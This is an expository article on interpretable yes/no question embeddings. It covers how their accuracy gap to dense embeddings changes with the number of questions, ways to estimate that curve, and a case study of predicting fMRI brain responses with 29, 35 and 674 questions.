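# How the accuracy of question-answer embeddings changes with the number of questions

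## Yes/no question embeddings and the gap to dense embeddings

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text, built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search systems use embeddings to find passages that match a query. Researchers use them to sort documents by topic, measure how similar two sentences are in meaning, and predict how a listener's brain responds to a story.

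Most modern systems rely on dense embeddings. A dense embedding is a vector of real numbers, often with several hundred or a few thousand entries, that a neural network called the encoder produces from the text. No single entry has a stated meaning. Entry 417 might be 0.31 for one text and −0.08 for another, and nobody can say which property of the texts makes the difference. In *QIME*, a paper on medical texts, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this opacity as an obstacle to analysing errors and to auditing a system in clinical use.

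Each entry in a question-answer embedding is the answer to a yes/no question about the text, so a person can read it. The designer fixes the list of questions, and a model answers them, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. These embeddings usually score below the best dense embeddings on the same task. Their scores tend to rise as the list of questions grows, but how far they can rise is unsettled. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* that it is still unclear how many questions general-purpose tasks need and how specific those questions should be.

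### From a text to a vector of answers

Oda and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health." Three questions ask whether the sentence is about health (yes, 1), whether it is about politics (no, 0), and whether it describes research (yes, 1), so its embedding is [1, 0, 1].

In general, let $Q = \{q_1, \dots, q_m\}$ be the list of questions and let $a_i(x)$ be the answer to question $q_i$ for the text $x$. The embedding is

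$$v_Q(x) = [a_1(x), a_2(x), \dots, a_m(x)] \in \{0,1\}^m.$$

The question-set size $m$ is also the number of dimensions, since each question contributes exactly one entry. The notation $v_Q(x)$ comes from *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, in which Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) named their method QA-Emb. Building a QA-Emb embedding means choosing questions instead of training an encoder's weights, as one would for a dense embedding.

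Benara and colleagues get the answers by prompting a language model with the text and one question at a time, so an embedding of $m$ questions takes $m$ calls to the model. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimate in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* that answering 10,000 questions about the 8.8 million passages of a standard search collection would cost 244,551 US dollars, even with a cheap model. They instead use the language model only on a sample of texts, and train one small classifier per question to imitate its answers. Each classifier takes a dense embedding as input and returns a score between 0 and 1. The answer is yes if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and no otherwise.

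One version of Tang and colleagues' method doesn't use answers. They compare the dense embedding of the text with that of every question and set the entries for the 256 closest questions to 1. An entry of 1 then means that the question is highly relevant to the text, which is similar to a yes answer but not the same.

With every method, an entry records the answering model's answer, which might differ from a careful person's. In Sun and colleagues' introductory example, the answer to "Is the article about AI?" is yes for the sentence "Apple is a technology company," though many readers would say no. The dimension's label is readable either way, but it describes the text only as accurately as the model answers the question.

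### Fitted weights and cosine similarity

One way to use the vector is to fit a linear model on it. The model gives each question a weight $\theta_i$ and predicts

$$\hat{y}(x) = b + \theta_1 a_1(x) + \dots + \theta_m a_m(x),$$

where $b$ is a constant. Suppose an editor wants to predict how many thousand readers an article will attract, and the fit gives $b = 1$ and the weights 2, −1 and 0.5 for the questions on health, politics and research. The sentence about exercise then gets a prediction of 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5. Benara and colleagues predict brain responses in this way with ridge regression, which chooses the weights that bring the predictions close to the measurements while a penalty keeps the weights small. For classification, the usual choice is logistic regression, which converts the weighted sum into a probability for each class.

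The other way needs no labels and no fitting. It compares two vectors directly by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors of zeros and ones the formula becomes a matter of counting:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\text{number of questions with a yes in both}}{\sqrt{\text{yeses in } u} \times \sqrt{\text{yeses in } v}}.$$

A second text, "Parliament debated a new health law", has the answers [1, 1, 0]. It shares one yes with the sentence about exercise, and each text has two yeses, so their cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Sun and colleagues call the number of shared yeses the cognitive load, because a person would have to read those questions to see why the two texts count as similar. Retrieval ranks passages by their cosine similarity to a query, and clustering usually uses the k-means algorithm, which groups vectors by distance.

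*CSRv2* (2026), a paper on sparse embeddings, describes the same division in MTEB, the standard benchmark for text embeddings. MTEB fits a logistic regression on the training texts for classification and uses plain cosine similarity for retrieval and sentence similarity. Some experiments combine fitting with cosine similarity. For example, in a small retrieval experiment, Benara and colleagues learned one multiplier per question from example queries, then compared the rescaled vectors by cosine similarity.

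The number of questions can affect fitted models and cosine similarity differently. A fitted model needs only the questions that bear on its target. One question may be enough to separate sports articles from cooking articles, and fitting can give useless questions a weight near zero. The main danger of a long list is that the model overfits when there are few labelled examples. Cosine similarity weights every question equally, so five near-identical questions about health count health five times, and the list has to cover every distinction that might matter for any pair of texts.

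A set of $m$ yes/no questions can produce at most $2^m$ different vectors, which sets a lower limit on $m$ for retrieval. Ten questions allow 1,024 vectors, so in a collection of a million passages, almost a thousand passages on average share each vector. A ranking based only on those answers cannot order passages with the same vector. Twenty questions allow slightly more than a million vectors, but in practice they yield far fewer, because answers to related questions are correlated and a narrow question gets a no for nearly every text.

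Results from dense vectors give some evidence that the accuracy a short embedding keeps depends heavily on the task. In *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026) took a dense embedding of 1,024 numbers, trained so that its leading numbers also work alone, and kept only the first eight. Retrieval kept 6% of its full-length score, classification with a fitted logistic regression 53%, and sentence similarity 79%. Retrieval and sentence similarity both use the cosine with no fitting, so whether a task involves fitting cannot fully explain these differences. How fine the distinctions must be seems to matter more, because a search must separate the right passage from its nearest competitors, and Ponel and colleagues note that this margin shrinks as the collection grows. The percentages are not fully comparable, since a classifier that guesses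 still gets some answers right. Eight leading numbers of a dense vector may also behave quite differently from eight questions, so the result is only a reason to look at each kind of task separately.

### Concept bottlenecks

Research on classifiers, mostly for images, separately produced a similar design, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named. A concept bottleneck predicts in two steps, $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. The function $g$ scores a list of named concepts in the input, and $f$ predicts the label from those scores alone. In the paper's knee x-ray task, the concepts are ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label is the severity of arthritis. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that score, which updates the prediction.

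A question-answer embedding with fitted weights has this same form, with $v_Q$ as $g$ and a linear model as $f$. Comparing two texts by cosine does not fit this form, because it uses no label and no $f$. Findings about concept bottlenecks therefore apply to embeddings with fitted weights, but only indirectly to search or similarity.

Even there, the two designs usually differ in their intermediate values: concept scores tend to be graded, while the answers in a question-answer embedding are usually binary. Koh and colleagues fit the classifier $f$ on true 0/1 concepts in one of their three training schemes and on real-valued scores in the other two. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes several later designs that compute each score as the similarity between the dense embeddings of an image and of the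 concept's description. Other designs prompt a model to say whether the concept is present, which is much closer to a question-answer embedding, where the answers may come from a language model that reads the text.

A yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information, while a score such as 0.7312 can carry much more, including information about the label that the concept's name does not express. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes real-valued concept scores as prone to this problem, known as information leakage. Matching a dense model's performance using 50 graded concepts is therefore weaker evidence about what 50 readable statements convey than matching it using 50 binary answers. Some methods fall between the two designs. Sun and colleagues' answers are binary but come from a dense embedding, and Benara and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the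 probability of a yes instead of rounding it.

### The gap and three ways it can behave

The gap is the score of the dense embedding minus the score of the question-answer embedding on the same task:

$$G(m) = A_{\text{dense}} - A_{\text{questions}}(m).$$

The dense score does not depend on $m$, so the gap shrinks exactly as fast as the question-answer score rises. The gap can be negative, and it varies with the dense encoder and the task, so a claim that questions have "closed the gap" means little unless it names both. Benara and colleagues' embedding predicts brain responses slightly better than BERT, an encoder from 2018, but somewhat worse than the best of the larger language models they tried. Against the same medical encoder, the best version of Tang and colleagues' embedding is marginally ahead in clustering and about eight points behind in retrieval.

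The invented numbers below show how $G(m)$ might develop, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Questions ($m$) | Gap closes | Gap stops at a floor | Compressed gap, easy test | Compressed gap, finer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 34 |
| 100 | 15 | 17 | 15 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 11 | 2 | 27 |

In cases where the gap closes, added questions keep capturing information that the dense embedding has and the shorter list missed, until the difference in accuracy is negligible.

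A floor is a positive gap that would remain however many questions of the same kind one added. In the table, it is about 11 points. Perhaps it exists because the task depends on the rhythm of the prose, while every question in the list is about its topic. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raises a related worry that reducing an input to a few expert-chosen concepts may lose whatever those concepts do not capture. That loss alone does not establish a floor, since more concepts might recover it. A finite experiment cannot observe a floor directly either, because a drop in the gap from 12 to 11 points between 1,000 and 10,000 questions fits both a floor and a very slow decline towards zero.

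A compressed gap looks small because the test is insensitive to the difference between the embeddings. The two right-hand columns describe the same embeddings on two tests. Suppose the easy test is to tell sports articles from cooking articles. The dense embedding scores 98 and the question-answer embedding scores 96, which leaves no room for a larger difference. On the finer test, which is to tell which sport an article covers and which team the writer favours, the dense embedding is still 27 points ahead. A test can also be insensitive when scores are far from the maximum. If the quantity to predict is mostly noise, as with many brain measurements, all embeddings score low and even a large difference in information changes the score very little. The columns for the closing gap and the easy test contain identical numbers, so distinguishing a closing gap from a compressed one requires another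 measurement.

Reaching the same score with fewer questions differs from all of these. Suppose a better way of choosing questions brings the gap in the floor column down to 12 points with 100 questions instead of 1,000. The whole curve has moved to the left, so the embedding takes less compute and is easier to read, which may be all a user wants. But the curve still levels off at 11 points, and the improvement is no evidence that those 11 points can be recovered.

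These distinctions matter because the gap helps show how much of what a dense embedding encodes can be expressed as questions a person can read. If the gap closes on a demanding test, plain yes/no questions can replace everything the dense vector contributes to that task, and a hospital or a court could use the readable version with little loss of accuracy. If the gap has a floor, part of the dense embedding's advantage can't be captured by such questions, or would need questions the answering model can't answer reliably. If the gap is only compressed, we can't tell which is true. Even when the gap closes, the embedding may need so many questions that a person can't take it in as a whole, though each question is readable. In Sun and colleagues' sentence-similarity tests, two texts had on average 449 yeses in common.

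## How a curve of accuracy against number of questions is estimated

An accuracy curve reflects both the number of questions, $m$, and how well they were chosen. How much each contributes depends on how the researchers varied $m$. For example, if a question-answer embedding scores 60 with 100 questions and 70 with 1,000, the extra 900 questions may have supplied missing information. But the first 100 may also have been poorly chosen, in which case a better 100 could have scored 70 too.

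### The frontier

Let $A(Q)$ be the score that the question set $Q$ would reach on an unlimited supply of new texts, for one fixed task, answering model and method of prediction. The frontier is the best such score at each size:

$$F(m) = \max_{|Q| = m} A(Q).$$

The maximum is over all yes/no questions anyone could write. $F(m)$ never falls as $m$ grows, because one can always add a question whose answer is no for every text. This adds a column of zeros, which changes neither a weighted sum nor a cosine. If a measured curve dips, the cause is the selection method, overfitting or noise.

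Nobody can compute the frontier. Benara and colleagues write down a version of the problem for brain responses and call direct optimisation difficult, since the search space is discrete and the set of valid questions is hard to specify. They had GPT-4 write 674 candidate questions instead, and kept 29 of them for a compact model. Even within that pool, the number of possible choices is

$$\binom{674}{29} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{50}.$$

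A computer that tested a billion sets of questions per second would need about $2 \times 10^{34}$ years to test them all. An exact algorithm might avoid testing every set, since it can sometimes prove that a whole family of sets is worse than one it has already found. But it would only find the best set of questions from the pool, judged on the training data, while the frontier also covers questions that GPT-4 didn't write.

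Any particular set $Q$ of $m$ questions has $A(Q) \le F(m)$, so every measured curve estimates $F(m)$ from below. If 29 questions score 80 on a clean test, then $F(29)$ is at least about 80, whatever method found them. A curve that levels off at 80 is weaker evidence that $F(m)$ levels off too, because the method may have missed better sets or the pool may lack the right questions. Since the curve is an estimate from below, the measured gap to a dense embedding is an upper estimate of the smallest gap that $m$ questions allow.

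### Ways of varying the number of questions

The approach that takes the least computation is to answer one long list of questions and then use only part of it. Sun and colleagues do this by shortening the output vector. If the list is in random order, its first $m$ entries are a random sample, and the score is that of a typical set. Otherwise, the score depends on which questions come first. Sun and colleagues write their questions for one cluster of similar texts at a time, so if the list kept that order, its first 500 entries could cover only a few subjects.

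In one experiment, Oda and colleagues draw random subsets of questions and average the scores over five draws. This estimates the mean of $A(Q)$ over all sets of size $m$ in the pool, which can be far below the best. Suppose that one question among 674 determines the label and the others are useless. The frontier is then at its maximum from $m = 1$. But a random set of 29 questions has only a 29/674, or 4.3%, chance of containing the decisive one, and the chance reaches one half at 337 questions. The average curve therefore rises in a straight line all the way to 674, as if the task needed hundreds of questions. The advantage of random sampling is that it keeps the kind of question constant, so a difference between two sizes comes from the number alone.

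With a fitted model, it matters whether the researchers refit the weights after removing questions. In *VLG-CBM*, a paper on concept bottlenecks for images, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) took three bird classifiers trained without a limit on the number of concepts and kept only the five largest weights for each class. Without refitting, between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed, compared with 0.12% for their own classifier, which they had trained to use about five concepts per class. Pruning without refitting measures how much the old weights relied on the removed concepts, not how accurate the model could be with the remaining ones.

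A regularisation path leaves the choice of questions to the fitting procedure. The usual tool is the elastic net, which adds a penalty on the weights $W$ to the prediction error $L(W)$ and minimises

$$L(W) + \lambda\left[\alpha \lVert W\rVert_1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2\right].$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, $\lVert W\rVert_2^2$ is the sum of their squares, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the two parts. The absolute-value part makes small weights exactly zero, which removes the corresponding questions. The squared part shrinks weights without making them zero and tends to spread weight among questions with similar answers.

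In the simplest case, with uncorrelated, standardised answers and half the mean squared error as the loss, a weight that would be $b$ without any penalty becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{sign}(b)\,\max(|b| - \lambda\alpha,\ 0)}{1 + \lambda(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight of 2 shrinks to 1 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 0.

At a high enough $\lambda$, every weight is zero. Lowering $\lambda$ in steps adds questions, and each step gives one point on the accuracy curve. Srivastava and colleagues multiply $\lambda$ by a constant factor until the model is close to the size they want, then delete the smallest weights to reach that size exactly. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) sets $\alpha$ to 0.99, so nearly all of the penalty is the kind that removes concepts.

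Benara and colleagues try 20 penalty strengths between 0.001 and 1, using a multi-task elastic net that keeps or drops each question for all 100 components of the brain response together. The elastic net also shrinks the weights it keeps, as it did with the weight of 2 above, so they refit the selected questions by ridge regression. The resulting curve gives the accuracy of only the question sets that this penalty selects. The list of selected questions may be less stable than the accuracy, since a small change in the data can swap one question for another that means almost the same.

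Greedy addition starts from an empty list, adds the question that helps most, and repeats. Building a list of 29 from 674 candidates this way takes 19,140 evaluations. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, use a fast version for concept bottlenecks. They fit the target to the concepts chosen so far by least squares and call what is left over the residual $R$. If $c_j$ is the column of concept $j$'s values across all inputs, the next concept is the candidate with the highest

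$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R\rVert_2}{\lVert c_j\rVert_2},$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero.

A greedy method can miss the best set of questions even when there are only three candidates. Suppose the label is whether an article reports a failed drug trial. Question A is whether the article is about a drug trial, and question B is whether it reports a failure. The answers to A and B are independent, and each is yes half the time. The label is yes when both answers are yes, and no otherwise. Question C is whether the article describes a disappointment for patients. Its answer agrees with the label 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of everything else.

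Question A alone predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, because a no determines the label and a yes leaves even odds. B does equally well and C reaches 90%, so the greedy method picks C first. Adding A raises the accuracy to 95%, because the prediction is certain in the half of cases where A is no, and C is right 90% of the time in the other half (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95). A and B together would have reached 100%. For one, two and three questions, the greedy curve is therefore 90%, 95% and 100%, while the frontier is 90%, 100% and 100%, even though a linear classifier can make full use of either pair.

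An elastic-net path on standardised answers also starts with C, because the first question to receive a non-zero weight is the one most correlated with the label. The correlation is 0.76 for C and 0.58 for each of A and B. In this example, a procedure that could also drop questions would correct this by removing C, which becomes redundant once A and B are both selected, but such a correction isn't guaranteed in general.

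Nested dropout trains one predictor for all sizes, whereas greedy addition and regularisation paths give a different predictor at each size. Stammer and colleagues take the method from a 2014 paper by Rippel and colleagues. The concepts stay in a fixed order, here the order the greedy search found them in. At each training step, the program picks a random length $l$, sets every entry after the first $l$ to zero, and updates the weights using the remaining entries. The trained predictor can use the first $l$ concepts for any $l$, so one training run gives the whole curve.

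Because all sizes share one set of weights, the curve will usually be somewhat lower than one made by refitting at every size. Suppose the target is $q_1 + q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are yes/no answers, each yes half the time, that agree in 80% of texts. The best weight for $q_1$ is 1 when $q_2$ is present and 1.6 when $q_2$ is missing, because $q_1$ partly predicts $q_2$, so no shared weight is best in both cases. Stammer and colleagues can also stop reading concepts once the predictor is confident about an input. The number of concepts read then differs from input to input, and only its average can go on the horizontal axis.

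The methods described so far take their questions from one pool. Oda and colleagues, in their main experiment, have a language model write a new list for each size, with broader questions on the shorter lists. This could come closer to the frontier at small $m$, where the answers to a handful of narrow questions would be no for almost every text. But the number of questions and their breadth now change together, so both can affect the slope of the curve. To control for this, they use the random subsets to compare broad questions with the same number of narrow ones.

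### Selection bias

The frontier is an upper limit for true scores. Measured scores also contain noise, so the highest measured score among several sets tends to be above that set's true score. If 100 equally good sets are scored with independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, which is about the standard error of an 80% accuracy on 1,600 test items, the highest measured score will on average be about 2.5 points too high. This bias is about 1.5 points with ten sets and 3.2 points with a thousand.

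In practice the noise is rarely independent, because researchers usually score all sets on the same texts. An easy batch of texts raises every score without affecting which set scores highest. If three quarters of the noise variance is common to all sets, the bias for 100 sets halves to about 1.25 points.

Selection bias can also change the shape of a curve. A pool of 674 questions contains only one set of size 674 but a vast number of size 29. Suppose the true score rises by 2 points between those sizes, and the researchers report the best of 100 sets at size 29. With independent noise, this selection inflates the score at 29 by 2.5 points, so the curve appears to fall by half a point. A reader would conclude that extra questions had stopped helping. The estimate from below can then even exceed the frontier.

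The remedy is to split the data into three parts. The first is used to choose the questions and fit the weights, the second to set $\lambda$ and any other tuning choices, and the third to measure the score once those choices are final. Cross-validation can replace the second part by holding out different portions of the training data in turn. Benara and colleagues tune on each listener's 79 or 82 training stories and measure the score on two other stories. Plotting the test score for every size is harmless as long as nobody then picks the best size from the plot and reports its score as if no other size had been tested.

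Error bars have to account for several sources of variation. If five random subsets of questions have scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, their mean has a standard error of 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. This measures only the variation from drawing questions from the pool. Estimating how the scores would change with other test texts requires resampling the texts. The best way to compare two question-set sizes is to compute the difference between their scores on each resample, because the noise they share cancels out.

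De Santis and colleagues report a spread of 0.13 points in accuracy over three training runs of M-CBM, their image classifier, on photographs of birds. All three runs used the same concepts and labels. When they used a different model to name and label the concepts, accuracy fell by 2.3 points. That model also produced fewer concepts, 195 instead of 278, so the drop isn't only noise. Still, the uncertainty about a list of concepts can be much larger than the error bar over training runs.

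### What counts as the number of questions

Two curves are comparable only if their horizontal axes show the same quantity. The question-set size $m$ is the number of questions the answering model has to answer, which determines the amount of computation. The number of questions with non-zero weight may be smaller than $m$, because fitting an elastic net can give some questions a weight of zero for every class, and these can be dropped.

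With several classes, a question may matter for one and be irrelevant to the others. The number of effective concepts (NEC), which Srivastava and colleagues introduced, is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

$$\text{NEC} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{r=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[W_{k,r} \neq 0],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $W_{k,r}$ is the weight of concept $k$ for class $r$. If three classes use two concepts each, with no overlap, the NEC is 2 although the model needs six concepts.

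De Santis and colleagues object that a fixed NEC is much stricter when there are few classes. Three classes with an NEC of 5 can use at most 15 concepts between them, yet a single class may look very different from one image to the next. One of their examples is the pineapple, which may be peeled or still growing in a field. They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts the concepts behind each decision. For input $i$ and class $r$, the contribution of concept $k$ is the absolute value of its score times its weight,

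$$u_k = |g_k(x_i)\,W_{k,r}|.$$

The NCC is the average number of contributions, taken from largest to smallest, needed to reach a chosen share of their total. The average is over all inputs and classes, and De Santis and colleagues set the share at 95%. If the contributions are 5, 3, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three add up to 9.6 out of 10, so this decision counts as 3. Under NEC, all five weights would count.

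De Santis and colleagues prove that NCC equals NEC when the share is 100%, provided that no concept score is exactly zero. Their standardised, real-valued scores meet this condition, but yes/no answers do not. A no is coded as 0, so it contributes nothing whatever its weight, and NCC counts only yes answers. Coding no as −1 instead, and adjusting the weights and the constant to match, would raise NCC without changing any prediction. An NCC figure for a question-answer embedding therefore means little unless readers know how the answers were coded.

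For M-CBM, the counts differ greatly. De Santis and colleagues trained one version with an NCC of 5 (at the 95% share) and another with an NEC of 5, on three image datasets.

| Count | CUB (200 bird species) | ISIC2018 (7 types of skin lesion) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts in the bottleneck | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Concepts with non-zero weight when NCC = 5 | 271 | 47 | 2,572 |
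| Concepts with non-zero weight when NEC = 5 | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |

The ImageNet model with an NEC of 5 thus has a size of 5, 2,343 or 2,648, depending on the counting method. A person can see what defines an average class by reading five concepts, but the model has to score all 2,343 before it can compare the classes. Plotting the model at 5 on the horizontal axis, beside a question-answer embedding with five questions, would therefore be badly misleading.

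The skin-lesion column supports the objection to NEC. With five non-zero weights for each of seven classes, the model can use at most 35 concepts, and it uses 29. The version with an NCC of 5 uses 47. On ImageNet, the same calculation allows 5,000 concepts, which is more than the full list contains, so the number of weights does not limit the vocabulary.

None of these weight-based counts applies to a plain cosine comparison, for which the corresponding measure is cognitive load, the number of yeses that two texts share. For 0/1 vectors $u$ and $v$ it equals the inner product $\sum_i u_i v_i$. Oda and colleagues extend the measure to retrieval, where the two texts are the query and the top-ranked passage, and to clustering, where a question counts only if its answer is yes for every text in the cluster. Adding a text to a cluster never raises the load, so a large, untidy cluster may appear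 easier to understand than a small, coherent one.

Cognitive load can change independently of $m$. Sun and colleagues tested an embedding with one dimension for each of the roughly 30,000 words and word pieces in BERT's vocabulary. Its average load in their sentence-similarity tests was 6, compared with 449 for their question-answer embedding, because two short sentences have few words in common. Raising the threshold for a yes also lowers the load without changing $m$.

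The measure also leaves out part of the explanation, because the yeses that two texts do not share affect their cosine similarity through its denominator. Two texts with one yes in common have a similarity of 0.5 if each has two yeses in total, and 0.1 if each has ten. The cognitive load is 1 in both cases, but a reader would have to look at the other eighteen yeses to see why the second pair scores so low.

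## Predicting brain responses with 29, 35 and 674 questions

Benara and colleagues developed QA-Emb to predict how a listener's brain responds to a spoken story, and they measured how accuracy changes when they cut the number of questions from 674 to a few dozen. Brain recordings are so noisy that even the best embeddings predict only a small part of the signal, which makes the accuracy gap between QA-Emb and dense embeddings hard to interpret.

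### The experiment

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity with a delay of several seconds. Three people listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories in a scanner that recorded about 100,000 voxels, or small regions of the brain. The training stories contain 27,449 time points, and the two test stories contain 639.

GPT-4 wrote the questions in response to six prompts. Some were simply requests for varied questions about meaning, or about sentences in first-person stories. One included an instruction to draw on the neuroscience and psychology literature, and another included sentences from the stories themselves. Two fairly small language models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered all 674 questions about each run of ten words. Benara and colleagues averaged the answers, so an entry can fall between 0 and 1 when the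 two models' answers differ.

They don't fit the 100,000 voxels one by one. They first reduce each listener's recording to 100 principal components, the 100 patterns of activity across the brain that together capture the most variance. If $x_t$ is the ten words before time point $t$, the model predicts component $c$ as

$$\hat z_c(t) = b_c + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \theta_{c,\ell}^{\top}\, v_Q(x_{t-\ell}).$$

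The $L$ lags let the model link words to a response that arrives seconds later, and cross-validation chooses $L$ from 4, 8 and 12. Each component needs $L \times m$ weights, so with eight lags, 674 questions require 5,392 weights and 29 questions require 232. The model reconstructs a prediction for every voxel from the predicted components. The score is the correlation between that prediction and the recording, averaged over voxels.

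With all 674 questions, the mean correlation across the three listeners is 0.116. Benara and colleagues report that this is 26% higher than the result for Eng1000, a readable embedding whose 985 entries each measure how often a word occurs with one particular other word. It is 5% higher than the result for BERT and 7% lower than that for the best LLaMA embedding, so the latter scored about 0.125. For LLaMA, they tried five layers in each of three models and chose the layer by cross-validation.

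These percentages depend on the number of lags. With eight lags, Eng1000 averages 0.092 and the lead over it is 26%. In a comparison elsewhere in the paper, Eng1000 averages 0.097, which reduces the lead to 20%. The number of lags matters even more for LLaMA. The scores below all use eight lags.

| Listener | Eng1000 | BERT | 674 questions | LLaMA, worst to best of 15 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
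| S01 | 0.067 | 0.080 | 0.084 | 0.045–0.076 |
| S02 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.124 | 0.088–0.119 |
| S03 | 0.117 | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.144–0.156 |

Every LLaMA layer predicts better than the questions for S03, the listener whose responses are easiest to predict, but no layer does for S01 or S02. LLaMA regains its overall lead with four lags because it does much better for those two listeners, with its best layers reaching 0.097 for S01 and 0.131 for S02. Changing the number of lags therefore changes which embedding predicts better for two of the three listeners, even though it has nothing to do with what either embedding encodes.

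### From 674 questions to 29

Benara and colleagues plot the accuracy curve from their elastic-net path for S03 only. Accuracy rises steeply at first and reaches 0.122 with 29 questions, just above the 0.118 of the complete Eng1000.

For the same listener, the paper reports two scores with all 674 questions, 0.141 in the table above and 0.136 in a comparison with an answering model that needs less compute. It does not specify which score was obtained with the same answering models and lags as the 29-question model. The 29 questions, about 4% of the full set, therefore keep roughly 87% to 90% of the full score, depending on which score is used.

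The remaining questions look more important when the scores are compared with the dense embedding's. The average LLaMA layer scores 0.150 for S03, so if the setups are comparable, the gap is about 0.03 with 29 questions and about 0.01 with 674. The 29-question list keeps nearly nine tenths of the 674-question score, but its gap to the dense embedding is two or three times as wide.

The paper also reports results with some prompts left out, which reduces the number of questions. The mean correlation is 0.111 with the 376 questions from the first three prompts, 0.115 with the 518 from the first five, and 0.116 with all 674 from the six prompts. These scores do not form a single curve with the score for 29 questions, because the elastic net chose those 29 from all 674, while the 376 are just the questions GPT-4 wrote first. The later prompts also ask for different kinds of questions, so the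 small rise might come from the kind of question rather than the number.

The pattern is less regular for individual listeners. S03's score rises at both steps, from 0.132 to 0.137 to 0.141. S02's falls by 0.002 at the first step and rises by 0.006 at the second, while S01's rises by 0.008 and then falls by 0.005. Benara and colleagues report standard errors below 0.001, but errors that small presumably come from treating the voxels as separate observations, so they don't measure how much the scores would change with two different test stories. Changes of 0.005 in either direction are a better guide to the uncertainty, and 29 questions lead Eng1000 by only 0.004. The result therefore supports only the claim that about thirty questions match Eng1000 for this listener.

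A better set of 29 questions probably exists, because some questions in this list overlap. It contains both "Does the sentence mention a specific location or place?" and "Does the sentence reference a specific location or place?", as well as three questions about dialogue and two about philosophical thoughts. Dropping one of the two location questions would probably reduce accuracy very little and make room for a different question. The best possible accuracy with 29 questions is therefore likely to be above 0.122. However, no handful of questions dominates the model. The smallest average weight in the list is more than half the largest, which belongs to a question about scepticism or disbelief.

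### The 35-question model

*Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up preprint by several of the same researchers, uses a different list, called QA-35. The researchers started with 606 questions, some written by hand and the rest by GPT-4, and cut them to 35.

In their conference slides, Benara and colleagues state that QA-Emb beats the baseline with only 35 questions, but the proceedings version of the first paper, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions*, gives 29. The slides include no list of questions and no score, so it is unclear whether they refer to a later run or to an early form of QA-35. Of the two documented models, one uses 29 questions from a pool of 674 and has a score for S03, and the other uses 35 questions from a pool of 606 and has scores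 averaged over listeners. Several questions occur in both, including those on technical terminology, proper nouns and cultural references. A question about journeys is only in the list of 35.

Singh and colleagues chose the 35 questions by stability selection, which repeats a sparse regression on many random subsets of the training data and keeps the features it selects consistently. The list tends to be more stable than one from a single elastic-net path. Singh and colleagues report that the selected questions were individually strong predictors and covered diverse information.

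QA-35 has a mean test correlation of 0.097 for the original three listeners, 13.9% above Eng1000's best score, which must have been about 0.085. Eng1000 scored higher in the first paper, so something else in the setup changed, and the drop from QA-Emb's 0.116 can't be attributed to the smaller number of questions alone. Singh and colleagues plot a curve for this model too and conclude that very few questions give strong predictions. The main text doesn't give a score for all 606 questions, so a ratio like the one for S03 can't be calculated from it.

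Singh and colleagues asked researchers to rate how important each of the 35 questions should be for predicting brain responses. The ratings from the twelve who replied correlated only weakly with the questions' actual predictive scores (0.31, p = 0.071). These researchers particularly underrated questions about technical terminology and cultural references. A list based on expert intuition might therefore need many more questions to reach the same accuracy as the selected ones.

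The short list also made it practical to test the questions one at a time. Singh and colleagues had S02 listen to two hours of synthetic stories, with each paragraph designed to emphasise one question. For 33 of the 35 questions, the measured response correlated positively with the map of fitted weights. The average correlation was only 0.16 over the whole cortex, but 0.43 in the best-predicted 1% of voxels. At that rate, testing all 606 questions would take about 35 hours of scanning.

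### "Outperforms" or "on par"

For the comparison with dense embeddings, Singh and colleagues added five listeners whose data had not been used to choose the questions, with five hours of recordings each. Averaged over all eight listeners, QA-35 scored 12.0% higher than LLaMA when the models were trained on all the stories. When they were trained on only five stories, about 75 minutes, QA-35 scored 43% higher than the best baseline.

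Singh and colleagues then tested the same questions on recordings from electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes on or in the brain and follows neural activity much faster than fMRI. Nine patients had listened to the same 30-minute podcast. Answering the 35 questions at three timescales (the current word, 1.5 seconds and 3 seconds of context) gave 105 features, and they added a spectral description of the sound. On 166 selected electrodes, this combined model "roughly matched" the dense embedding from GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, at many of the time lags tested.

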